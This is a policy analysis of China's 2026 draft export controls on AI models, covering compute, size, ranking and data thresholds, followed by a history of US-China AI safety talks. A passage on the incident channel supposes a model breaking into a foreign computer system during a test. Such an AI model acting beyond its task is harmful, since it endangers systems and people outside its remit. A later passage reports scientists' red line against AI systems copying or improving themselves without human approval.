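The compute figure is the same one the United States chose for closed model weights in January 2025, in a rule that never took effect. Yuyuan Tantian contrasts China's approach with the American rule because the rule sorted countries into groups, but does not mention that the two use the same figure.

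A developer can estimate how long it would take to reach the threshold from the size of its cluster:

days = training compute ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × 86,400)

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so training achieves only a share of their top speed, called utilisation. An Nvidia H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 35% utilisation, 10,000 chips of that speed together perform 3.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and take about 28.6 million seconds, or 331 days, to reach 10²⁶ operations. With 50,000 chips it would take 66 days.

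Training DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, would have taken 11 days on the first cluster. Few Chinese companies could spare 10,000 good chips for most of a year, so the compute test would apply only to the richest developers for now. It would apply to more developers every year as chips improve, unless the ministries raise the threshold.

The size test is easier to apply, because anyone with the file can count the weights. It also catches models that the compute test misses. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion weights but uses only 95 billion of them for each token. By the rule of thumb, Alibaba would have had to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, nearly 12 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. The rule leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises on tasks, which now takes a lot of compute. Even so, Qwen3.8-Max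 probably falls under the compute threshold while exceeding the size limit by a fifth.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 also exceeds the 2-trillion-weight limit. Its 2.8 trillion weights made it the world's largest open model when it appeared in July, according to Science and Technology Daily's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026). Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) put the limit in its subheading, ahead of the other tests. A developer could avoid the limit with little loss of performance by building a model with 1.9 trillion weights, so it may affect model design more than exports.

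The top-ten test is much harder to apply. Rankings depend on the benchmarks chosen, and DeepSeek and the US government already disagree about how far V4 Pro trails the best American models. Rankings also depend on what counts as one model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could fill most of the places if every version counts separately, but several Chinese developers would be on the list if only each company's best model counts. A model could also rank ninth on the day of its release and fifteenth a month later, so a company that waited might no longer need a licence.

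Still, the ranking test is the least likely of the three to become outdated. The catalogue already tends to track the frontier, and a ranking does this within the entry itself, without any revision. A small, efficient model also cannot escape the test by using less compute.

### Models trained on protected data

The data tests would apply to models of any size. A model trained on China's core data, the most strictly controlled class, would be prohibited technology, and one trained on important data would be restricted. Until now, developers did not know whether China's data rules covered model weights. Under the draft, that would depend on the class of the training data, and officials would not have to show that the model could reproduce any of it.

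The ministries propose an allowance of 0.1% for important data, so that a trace of it in the training set does not make the whole model restricted. If officials count the share in tokens, the allowance for a model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, as V3 was, would be 14.8 billion tokens, or about 60 gigabytes of text. A collection of maps or infrastructure records could easily fit within that.

For a specialised model, the result depends on which training data the share is measured against. Suppose a company takes an open model that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens and trains it further on 200 million tokens of records from a power grid, all of them important data. The records make up about 0.001% of all the data the model has been trained on, far below the allowance, but 100% of the data the company used. Measuring against the company's own training data makes more sense for security,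 because the model learns about the grid from that data. Measuring against all the training data would exempt nearly every adapted model.

Developers would also have to know which of their data is important, and the official catalogues are still incomplete. For data exports, a company can treat data as unimportant until an authority declares otherwise, but the commerce ministry may not follow that rule when deciding whether a model needs a technology licence.

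### Which transfers count as exports

Because the ministry's test is whether restricted technology leaves China, companies could keep selling foreigners access to a restricted model through an API, an app, a web page or an online software service. But installing the model on a server abroad would count as an export.

The ministry also exempted lightweight versions that run on a user's own device, such as a phone or a car. This departs from its general principle, because the weights of these versions leave China. Officials may reason that a model small enough for a phone is too weak to matter, or that it is a product rather than a technology. They did not define "lightweight", so a company that compressed its flagship model to run on a workstation would not know whether the exemption applied.

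A company that installs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad may qualify for an automatic licence, because the ministry considers the risk there "relatively controllable". The six cases below show how the parts of the draft work together. In the third, fourth and fifth, the model meets one of the tests for restricted models.

| Case | Since 16 October 2026 | If the ministries adopt the draft |
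|---|---|---|
| Open release outside the top ten, and below the other tests | No registration | No licence |
| Open release inside the top ten | Register | Automatic licence |
| API access only | No registration | Not an export |
| Installed on a foreign customer's server | Register | Ordinary licence |
| Installed on the developer's own foreign cloud | Register if a foreign subsidiary receives the right to use it | Probably an automatic licence |
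| Trained on core data | Register | Prohibited |

Ranking outside the top ten is not enough on its own to decide the first case. For example, an open model in twentieth place with 2.4 trillion weights would be restricted, and its developer would need an automatic licence.

A developer that publishes a top-ten model gets a licence almost at once, even though this makes the weights permanently available to everyone. Installing the same model for one bank in Frankfurt, under a contract that forbids copying, carries less risk, but the developer must go through the ordinary two-stage procedure and get a letter of intent before it can negotiate. The difference reflects the government's support for open source. It also means that ordinary licences will mostly concern models that companies keep closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, because once a developer has published a model, the exemption for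 published technology should cover any later installation abroad.

The fifth case favours large companies. Alibaba runs its own data centres in Singapore, Frankfurt and elsewhere, and could offer a closed model from them under an automatic licence. A start-up that rents computers from a foreign cloud company may have to argue that they count as its own. If officials disagree, the start-up can still serve foreign customers from China through an API, but it loses those who insist that their data stay in their own region.

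In the sixth case, the model cannot be exported in any way, including by publication. It is less clear whether foreigners could use it through an API, because the ministry's exclusion for API access refers to "restricted" models and does not mention prohibited ones. The ministry's reasoning, that an API transfers no technology, would also apply to prohibited models, but few companies that trained a model on core data would want to rely on that.

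### Automatic licences and published technology

An automatic licence is still a licence. China has long used the device for some freely traded goods when it wants to monitor the trade without limiting it. For AI the ministry promises that exports can leave more or less as soon as the company has filed, a practice it calls *ji bao ji chu*. Five kinds of transfer would qualify:

- publishing AI technology as open source;
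- building and running a Chinese company's own computing centres abroad;
- sending a chip design to a foreign factory for production;
- joint research that uses foreign resources;
- work on international technical standards.

Most of these exceptions allow things that Chinese companies already need to do. A chip designer that uses a factory in Taiwan or South Korea has to send it the complete layout of the chip, which could be a restricted export under the new entries. Without the exception, the government would have made it harder for its own companies to get chips, in addition to the American controls.

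By placing open release on this list, the ministry also settled whether publishing weights is an export, because publication would not need an automatic licence otherwise. Until October, a developer could argue that it was simply putting files on a website. That argument is now weak, and the government could use a legal procedure to stop a particular release, by refusing it an automatic licence. The ministry has not said when it would do so.

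Technology already in the public domain, through open-source release or academic papers, would be exempt from the controls. The exemption would cover the many Chinese models that people abroad have already downloaded, including Kimi K3 despite its size. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) presented it as an example of how the rules make policy more predictable. The training data and code that developers usually withhold are not in the public domain, so a company that licensed a published model's training system to a foreign partner could still need permission.

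### Easier terms for members of a new organisation

The ministry also promised "more convenience and support" for technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, when the exports serve training and capacity-building, technology sharing or joint rule-making. China launched the organization at the Shanghai conference in July, with headquarters in the city and 29 founding signatories. No major Western democracy was among them, according to Asia Society, which describes the organization as an initiative on infrastructure and skills aimed at the Global South.

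The ministry did not specify the terms. Members might get faster licences, or permission for transfers that other countries would not get, such as installing a restricted model on a government's own servers. For a country with few chips and no leading laboratory, that could be a good reason to join.

This promise is in tension with the official description of the catalogue. The spokesperson said the revision targets no particular country, and Yuyuan Tantian criticised Washington for sorting countries by group and camp. China offers better treatment to a group of countries that it helped bring together, though it does not name countries to be refused. Companies in Kenya and Germany could apply for the same model and face different procedures, depending on whether their governments had joined the group.

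### Registration before export

The new licences and bans will apply only when the ministries adopt the revised catalogue, but the duty to register took effect at once. According to MOFCOM's announcement, anyone exporting one of the 40 technologies must first register on the ministry's online platform for technology trade. This requirement also covers exports that had begun by 16 October but were not complete.

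Four events trigger the duty:

- the exporter transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad, for instance by assigning a patent;
- it licenses technology held in China for use abroad;
- the owner or actual controller of technology in China changes to a foreign party;
- the ministry requires registration in some other case, by notice or similar means.

An open release most naturally comes under the second, because an MIT or Apache licence gives people abroad the right to use the model. The third is relevant to founders who want to sell their company or move it abroad. If the rule had been in force in 2025 and Manus had met the performance test for agents, its move to Singapore would probably have triggered registration, because control passed to a company abroad at that point. Officials would have heard about the transfer months before Meta's purchase, while the engineers and the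 Beijing companies were still within their reach.

The form covers the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected value of the deal. An exporter may include several technologies in one form if it sends them to the same recipient at one time. These fields suit a contract, but a developer about to post weights on Hugging Face has no recipient to name and is releasing the weights worldwide for free.

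Each company has to decide whether its technology is on the list, as exporters already do under the existing catalogue. For a model, this includes judging whether it is among the ten best in the world before most outsiders have tried it.

The announcement requires registration but mentions no approval or waiting period. Its stated purposes are to learn the demand for such exports, improve management and prevent potential risks. The proposed bans are therefore not yet in force. Until the revision takes effect, a company could in principle register the export of a technology on the prohibited list and go ahead. Other laws, including the rules on data, would still apply. The ministry would also know about the export in advance, and with the State Council's approval it could impose a temporary ban under article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law.

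ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, likewise notes in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) that exporters must register in advance until a final list takes effect. Officials may learn more about foreign deals from this interim arrangement than from a public consultation, because companies have to report every deal they carry out but may say little in their comments about the ones they are planning.

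### DeepSeek and MiniMax register

Late on 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed an open release and licensing for overseas use. The account cited the two companies as evidence against rumours that China was about to block AI exports.

English-language reports claimed more than the original does. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, translated the sentence as saying that the companies had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", and other outlets described it as approval. The Chinese text says the companies went through the registration formalities and then released and licensed their models. It does not mention anyone granting them a right. Another ChinaTechNews article pointed out that foreigners were already using DeepSeek's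 models.

Yuyuan Tantian did not name the models or the foreign licensees, and neither company immediately replied to Reuters. If its account is right, registration took days rather than months for two prominent companies in the first week, when officials had good reason to act quickly. The registrations also suggest that the companies either thought their models met one of the tests or preferred to register when in doubt, since a company has little to gain from arguing that its new flagship model ranks outside the top ten.

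### How companies and analysts reacted

Chinese lawyers and industry analysts mostly welcomed the draft, at least in the state media that quoted them. Liu Hongmei told Yuyuan Tantian that companies could still apply to export restricted technology, so the rules would not upset their plans abroad. She and her colleague wanted clearer instructions on how to apply the rules. Zhao Qiuyan, a researcher at a machinery industry portal, told Global Times that the graded treatment of models showed the approach was precise. Given the portal's specialty, the comment is little evidence of how AI developers would fare.

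Cui Fan, the trade-law professor whose remarks signalled the government's position on TikTok in 2020, gave Global Times an economic reason for updating the catalogue. He said that some countries restrict China's research while forcing Chinese companies to transfer technology, and that updating the catalogue keeps others from "cherry-picking" the most advanced Chinese work. His reason explains the chip and solar entries better than the ministry's safety argument does. It also fits the top-ten test, which measures how valuable a model is rather than how dangerous it is.

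Foreign analysts were more wary. Leonhard Xu of the Berlin consultancy Sinolytics said it would take time to assess a measure this broad, and noted that registration applied immediately, even to exports under way. He stressed that most export controls are not bans. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer at the firm BZW, warned that registration extends beyond ordinary technology transfers to cross-border investments and company sales, especially in biopharmaceuticals. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator now at the Asia Society, thought the draft showed how fragile the trade truce was and that Washington might soon retaliate. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) summarises all three analysts' views.

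Washington tightened its rules on foreign data centres a month later but did not mention the Chinese draft. A rule that complex was probably in preparation well before October, so the timing alone is weak evidence of retaliation.

There is less evidence of what open-source developers think. Yuyuan Tantian said in a second post on 23 October that internet users abroad were urging other Chinese open models to follow DeepSeek and MiniMax, but the account was defending the policy and had chosen which comments to cite. Developers who build on Chinese models have the most at stake. The draft does not affect anything they have already downloaded, but they are uncertain about the next generation. In July, Gradient Flow advised against assuming that every future release would be open. The October draft only partly resolves that concern, because an automatic licence removes a legal obstacle but gives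 companies no new reason to publish.

### After the comments closed

The public could send comments by email, fax or post until 15 November. The ministries asked for views on the list of technologies, the numerical thresholds, the control policy and the easier procedures, so any of the tests could still change. No final catalogue appears to have come out by early December, and the announcement gives no date for one. Registration continues until the revised catalogue takes effect.

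In earlier revisions, the ministries took about six and a half months to finalize the January 2025 draft on battery technology and almost a year to finalize the December 2022 draft. At those speeds, the AI entries would take effect between late April and early October 2027. The ministries left the July 2018 draft unfinished for two years, until the TikTok sale made it useful.

AI companies may also win changes, as the makers of laser radar did in 2023. They can point out that a Chinese open model had already passed the 2-trillion limit by July 2026. The ministries could raise the limit, or leave it and rely on automatic licences. The choice would matter little to companies that publish their models, but if the limit stayed, a company with a large closed model would need an ordinary licence for each foreign customer that wanted its own copy.

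## 2023 to 2026: US-China talks on AI risk

American and Chinese officials have discussed the dangers of AI since 2023, while their governments restricted each other's access to chips and metals. By early December 2026 the two governments had said that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons, opened a dialogue on AI, and promised to set up a channel for reporting incidents. These are all political statements, and neither government has signed a binding commitment to the other on AI or agreed to let the other check what it does.

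### Bletchley and Geneva, 2023 to 2024

The United States and China were among the 28 countries that, with the European Union, signed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023. The signatories wrote that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to work together on identifying the risks. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo represented the United States. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, whose ministry publishes the export catalogue jointly with China's commerce ministry. Wu said that all countries, whatever their size, have an equal right to develop and use AI. The declaration imposes no duties and does not mention export controls or open release. On the second day of the summit, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with leading companies that governments would help test new models before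 release.

Two weeks later President Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed to hold government talks on AI risk. The officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House's National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese team, which included officials from the science and industry ministries, the planning agency and the internet regulator. The list China published did not include the commerce ministry.

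Export controls came up in Geneva only as a complaint. Before the talks, an American official told reporters that Washington would not negotiate its policies on protecting technology. Afterwards, China said it had stated its "stern position" on American restrictions, while the White House said its delegation had raised China's misuse of AI. The two sides published no joint text and held no second round before Biden left office.

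### The statement on nuclear weapons

At their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time the two countries had taken this position together. They signed no document, but each government included the commitment in its own account of the meeting, in nearly the same words, and added that military AI should be developed prudently and responsibly. The United States had already said in 2022 that it would keep a human "in the loop" for such decisions, so the statement changed little on the American side.

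The commitment covers only the decision itself. A military could still use AI to read its radar data, warn of an attack and recommend targets, as long as a person gives the order. If that person has only a few minutes to decide and only the AI's assessment to go on, they may have little control. Neither country could verify that the other was complying, because states keep their command systems highly secret.

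### The talks move into the trade negotiations

When President Trump met Xi in Busan in October 2025 to confirm the truce on rare earths, neither side announced anything on AI risk. According to the Chinese account, Xi said the two countries had good prospects for cooperating on AI, telecoms fraud and infectious disease. Trump told reporters they had discussed chips, though not Nvidia's most advanced ones. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists Chinese commitments on fentanyl, rare earths and American chip companies.

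During Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the two leaders agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, thought the two governments had put most of their effort into preserving the trade truce, and noted that the summit produced no new export controls. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai were more hopeful and thought the meeting had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for bilateral talks.

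In July, Reuters reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side, according to Quartz (2026). The officials were to discuss the risks of the most powerful models and the tensions caused by competition, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

The two sides met in New York on 20 September, during the talks on extending the truce. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation in talks with Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) devotes most of its account to trade and one sentence to AI. On 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the Chinese commerce ministry's spokesperson called this the first AI dialogue and said it had been held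 under the two sides' economic and trade consultation mechanism. The foreign ministry had run the talks in Geneva, but AI was now part of the negotiation that had produced the truce.

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. The two sides agreed to establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Quotations in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show that the American text is almost identical, except that it uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use that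 term, but the Chinese list uses "AI".

Bessent described the agenda in more detail on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not list these topics. The Straits Times also reports that Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

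### The incident channel

Bessent has described the channel as a way for each government to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), nobody has said publicly who would staff it, what counts as an incident, or what a government should do when it receives a warning.

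That description fits closed models better than open ones. If an OpenAI model broke into a Chinese computer system during a test, OpenAI could learn of it from its own records, and Washington could warn Beijing. If a criminal in a third country used a modified copy of Qwen to shut down American hospitals, Alibaba would have no records of it, and Beijing would probably hear about the attack from Washington. The two governments would then have to decide whether a model that anyone can download still counts as China's.

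Separately, the US and Chinese militaries agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The ministry does not mention AI in connection with the memorandum.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing two different commitments, first about "any military decisions" and then that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The first would cover a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles, but the second probably would not.

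Only the American side has described this agreement in public. In Xinhua's account of the meeting, reproduced in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi asks for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control. The account does not mention military decisions. Xi may have agreed to Bessent's version in private, or Bessent may have turned a general remark into a specific promise. Until Beijing confirms the agreement, it is weaker than the nuclear statement, which both governments published.

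The governments had promised to hold the next round of the dialogue in November, but by 17 November they had not announced a separate date for it. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's published remarks mention a separate session. The leaders expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

| Meeting | Who led | What both sides agreed on AI | Export controls |
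|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Raimondo; Wu | Advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm; cooperate on identifying risks | Not in the declaration |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Chhabra and Center; Yang | Nothing joint | China complained; the United States refused to negotiate |
| Lima, November 2024 | Biden; Xi | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Xi criticised American restrictions |
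| Busan, October 2025 | Trump; Xi | Nothing on AI risk | Main subject, with tariffs |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump; Xi | Launch a dialogue | No new controls announced |
| New York and Washington, September 2026 | Bessent, then Trump; He, then Xi | Dialogue on risks and benefits; incident channel | Truce extension in the same talks |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump; Xi | By the American account, human involvement in military decisions | Discussed and left unresolved |

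### Did the two sides connect safety with export controls?

The same officials discussed both subjects in 2026, often in the same week, but no published text makes a safety commitment depend on an export control or vice versa. China's September list has the truce extension and the AI dialogue as separate items. No official account of the meetings mentions discussion of open release or foreign access to Chinese models. The closest is a July report in Asia Times (2026) that intellectual property protection would be near the top of the September agenda. That could include the training of Chinese models on answers from American ones, but the published outcomes do not mention intellectual property. Bessent's plan to discuss testing before release is also relevant to open models, which developers cannot recall once released.

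American officials say that safety and competition are separate matters. Bessent told CNBC that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", days after the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. AsiaOne reports that he also called a technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. By that argument, the chip controls are also a safety measure, so Washington has a reason to keep them even if the talks go well.

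Chinese officials usually treat American controls as an obstacle to cooperation on AI. They said so in Geneva, and China's proposals to other countries reflect the same view. They have not offered to relax their own controls in return for a safety agreement, although the commerce ministry called for dialogue alongside its October draft.

### Who would negotiate for China

Vice-Premier He Lifeng outranks the ministers who run export policy. Before 2023 he headed the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency whose office blocked the Manus sale. The commerce ministry, which speaks publicly for the trade consultations, also runs technology-export licensing and drafted the AI controls. A Chinese delegation like the one in New York could therefore offer to approve or delay particular exports, which Yang Tao's team in Geneva was much less able to do.

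Commerce officials can contribute less on technical questions. The internet regulator runs the security assessments for chatbots, and the science and industry ministries handle research and standards. China's counterpart to the British and American testing institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities and state laboratories formed in early 2025. It has no licensing powers. Promises about weapons would require the armed forces to take part. A serious agreement would probably involve all of these bodies, with He Lifeng or the Communist Party's foreign-affairs office settling disputes among them.

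On the American side, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the talks, but the Commerce Department under Howard Lutnick decides which chips China may buy. Bessent had publicly described differences between the two departments over chip restrictions, but he played them down after Shenzhen. Commerce also contains CAISI, which tests Chinese models. If China asked for chips in return for a safety commitment, Bessent would need either Lutnick's cooperation or an order from Trump.

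### China's offers to other countries

Xi announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, a day after the United States tightened its chip rule and two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The initiative calls for keeping AI under human control and for grading and testing systems by risk. It also opposes using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to disrupt the AI supply chain, which refers to the American chip controls without naming them.

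Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Three days earlier, the Trump administration had published its own plan, which called for stricter enforcement of chip controls and for selling complete American AI systems to allies. The Chinese plan calls on governments to assess risks, share information about threats, prepare for emergencies and work on common testing standards. It also promotes open-source communities and the open flow of "non-sensitive" technical resources. That wording allows for an export catalogue, and the plan does not say how to decide what is sensitive. The plan creates no obligations or inspections.

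Li proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at the same conference, and China launched it in July 2026. Trump and Xi had agreed on a dialogue two months before the launch, so the dates don't support the claim by Chinese commentators, reported by Asia Times, that Washington sought the September talks because it feared this coalition. The commerce ministry has promised members easier technology exports, which links export rules to AI governance, but China has not made the easier exports conditional on any safety standard.

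The United States has stayed out of such projects. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any central international control of AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump again opposed global regulation at the Shenzhen summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. On 30 November 2026, the office of Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, including disclosure of incidents and independent checks. China and the United States, both G20 members, already endorse human control in general terms, but neither has accepted independent checks.

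### Proposals for an agreement

Most of the modest proposals concern communication. Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche draws on Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow to argue that a channel needs shared criteria for what counts as an incident and a common understanding of how to respond. Without them, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. EconoTimes summarises both proposals. Neither requires changing chip controls or the export catalogue, though a Chinese laboratory would still have to clear some test records under the rules on data exports.

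Former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and Harvard scholar Graham Allison urged direct talks between Biden and Xi in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), a month before the two presidents agreed to hold government talks. They cited the precedent of nuclear arms control, in which rivals began limiting weapons while still competing to build them. In 2020, former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying and retired American general John Allen wrote about placing some targets off limits to AI-enabled weapons. An agreement of that kind would restrict how militaries use AI, so companies could go on exporting models as before.

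Fu also defended open release as a safety measure at a public discussion before the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, accepted part of her case but said that openness also helps criminals. If Beijing shares Fu's view, it would resist an agreement that treats publishing model weights as dangerous.

Bengio and leading Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, have nonetheless agreed on some demanding measures at a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In October 2023 they called on governments to require registration of models above a capability threshold, including open-source copies and modified versions. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed red lines, including one that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Venice that September they asked states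 to agree on incident reporting and on warning signs that would trigger a response, and to fund research into verification.

China's pre-export registration collects a little of this information, but only about exports, and officials do not share it with other governments. The scientists want registration to depend on a model's capability, wherever the model is used. Export rules would then matter mainly as a source of records, and the two countries could register models without deciding who may buy them.

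A much stricter plan comes from Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that believes superintelligent AI is likely to cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), they propose that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Parties would put any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips under monitoring, and would stop research that could lead to superintelligence or defeat inspections.

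By the rule of thumb, training DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 times as much computation as the proposed limit would allow. China's draft export threshold is a hundred times the limit. Export rules are also very different from this kind of agreement, since the October draft would not limit what a Chinese company trains or uses at home.

Scher and colleagues' plan depends on knowing where the chips are. The United States would have to open its own data centres to inspection, and China would have to account for chips it obtained despite American controls. Limits on chip exports would remain, but the two countries would need to apply them jointly to outsiders instead of one using them against the other. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

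*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, relies more on deterrence. They expect each power to threaten sabotage if a rival nears a decisive lead. They also propose that rivals track chips and secure the weights of the most capable models to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, as the nuclear powers did with fissile material. The proposal assumes strong export controls on chips and would conflict with China's plan to grant automatic licences for publishing even its best models.

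*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, a 2025 paper by Ben Bucknall and colleagues, considers whether joint work in each field could advance dangerous capabilities, expose secrets or give a rival an opening to do harm. The paper favours work on verification methods and shared protocols, such as a common procedure for running a test. American and Chinese laboratories could develop these without exchanging weights, and the governments would need them to check compliance with any of the stricter agreements.

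## Do the controls help a safety agreement or drive a race to withhold technology?

China and the United States have kept safety commitments and export controls formally separate, so people disagree about how China's controls would affect a future agreement. Some see the controls as something to bargain with, or as administrative groundwork for an agreement. Others think China is copying American efforts to hold back a rival, or pursuing industrial policy alongside ordinary security regulation.

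### Four views of the controls

The argument that controls provide leverage rests mainly on rare earths. For years Washington refused to negotiate over its export controls, which it called national security measures. The trade-law professor Cui Fan argues in an essay translated by Geopolitechs that this changed in June 2025 at talks in London, which the US commerce secretary attended. Washington agreed to remove several restrictions, while China resumed approving export licences. The research firm Rhodium Group likewise interprets the American reversal on Nvidia's H20 chip that summer as an implicit admission that China's pressure had worked. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar argument about American strength in May 2026, when he said Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the US led in AI (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful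 Models*).

China's commerce ministry comes closest to the view that the controls could help run a safety agreement. Its answers on the October draft say that controls on dangerous AI tools should prevent misuse and advance the international governance of AI, and call for dialogue with other countries on the spread of the technology and the risk of losing control of it. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a commentary from the British think tank Chatham House, recommends similar controls to the United States and its allies. It proposes compute thresholds, limits on what people can ask a model to do and at what scale, and checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud. It warns that if countries act separately, people will exploit the gaps between national systems. Neither the ministry nor Chatham House proposes a joint US-Chinese system, but an agreement would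 need controls of this kind. A government cannot credibly promise to hold back a dangerous model if it has no legal procedure for stopping a release, and China had no clear one until October 2026.

RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, thinks China's export controls increasingly resemble the American system they were built to counter, though it was writing mainly about the measures against Japanese companies. Hsiao (2026), in *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls*, extended the comparison to AI models, which both governments increasingly treat as strategic assets. The October draft supports this view, since it uses the same compute threshold as the withdrawn American rule on model weights. Some Americans openly defend withholding technology. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, told a Senate committee that export controls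 were important for preserving America's technological, economic and security position. A government with that aim has little reason to give up its controls, whatever it is offered in return.

One objection is that a government intent on withholding technology would not offer almost automatic licences for publishing its best models. Those who think China is withholding technology can reply that the ordinary licences still apply to closed flagship models and chip designs, and that officials could tighten the terms for open release later. Cui also objects that China's control system is much smaller than that of the United States. In October 2025 China controlled just over 900 items and listed 82 foreign organisations, while the United States controlled more than 3,000 items and listed about 1,100 organisations in mainland China. China has since added Japanese and European organisations, but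 not nearly enough to close the gap. Cui's figures are good evidence that China restricts less than the United States, but they do not show the direction of China's policy.

The commerce ministry called the draft a routine revision aimed at no country, which fits the view that the controls are industrial policy and ordinary regulation. Seventeen of the 40 technologies concern solar power and biomedicine, which have little to do with AI safety. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, saw the draft as a response to Western sovereignty requirements for AI and other technologies, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, gave a domestic explanation on the Trivium China Podcast in July. She thinks Meta's purchase of Manus showed regulators that they lacked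 the means to stop valuable technology from leaving. She says they are now weighing the competitiveness of Chinese models against cybersecurity risks and their own ability to control what leaves.

The timing seems to be only weak evidence against this explanation. The ministries published the draft less than four weeks before the trade truce was due to expire, and registration began at once, but officials had begun preparing the draft months earlier. Starting registration immediately also has an ordinary regulatory purpose, because it lets officials see whether companies are rushing technology out before the new rules apply.

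Beijing may have different motives for different entries. The solar entries look like industrial policy, and the ban on exporting malicious-code tools looks like security regulation. A negotiator mainly needs to know how much Beijing wants each control for its own sake.

### When a control gives leverage

A control gives its holder leverage under four conditions. The other side must want the item, lack a good substitute and believe that access will last once the holder restores it. The holder must also value the concession it would receive more than the control it would give up. For a bargain in which Beijing relaxes a control in return for an American concession, the conditions are:

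Washington accepts if: chance that access lasts × value of access > cost of the concession

Beijing accepts if: value of the concession > value of keeping the control

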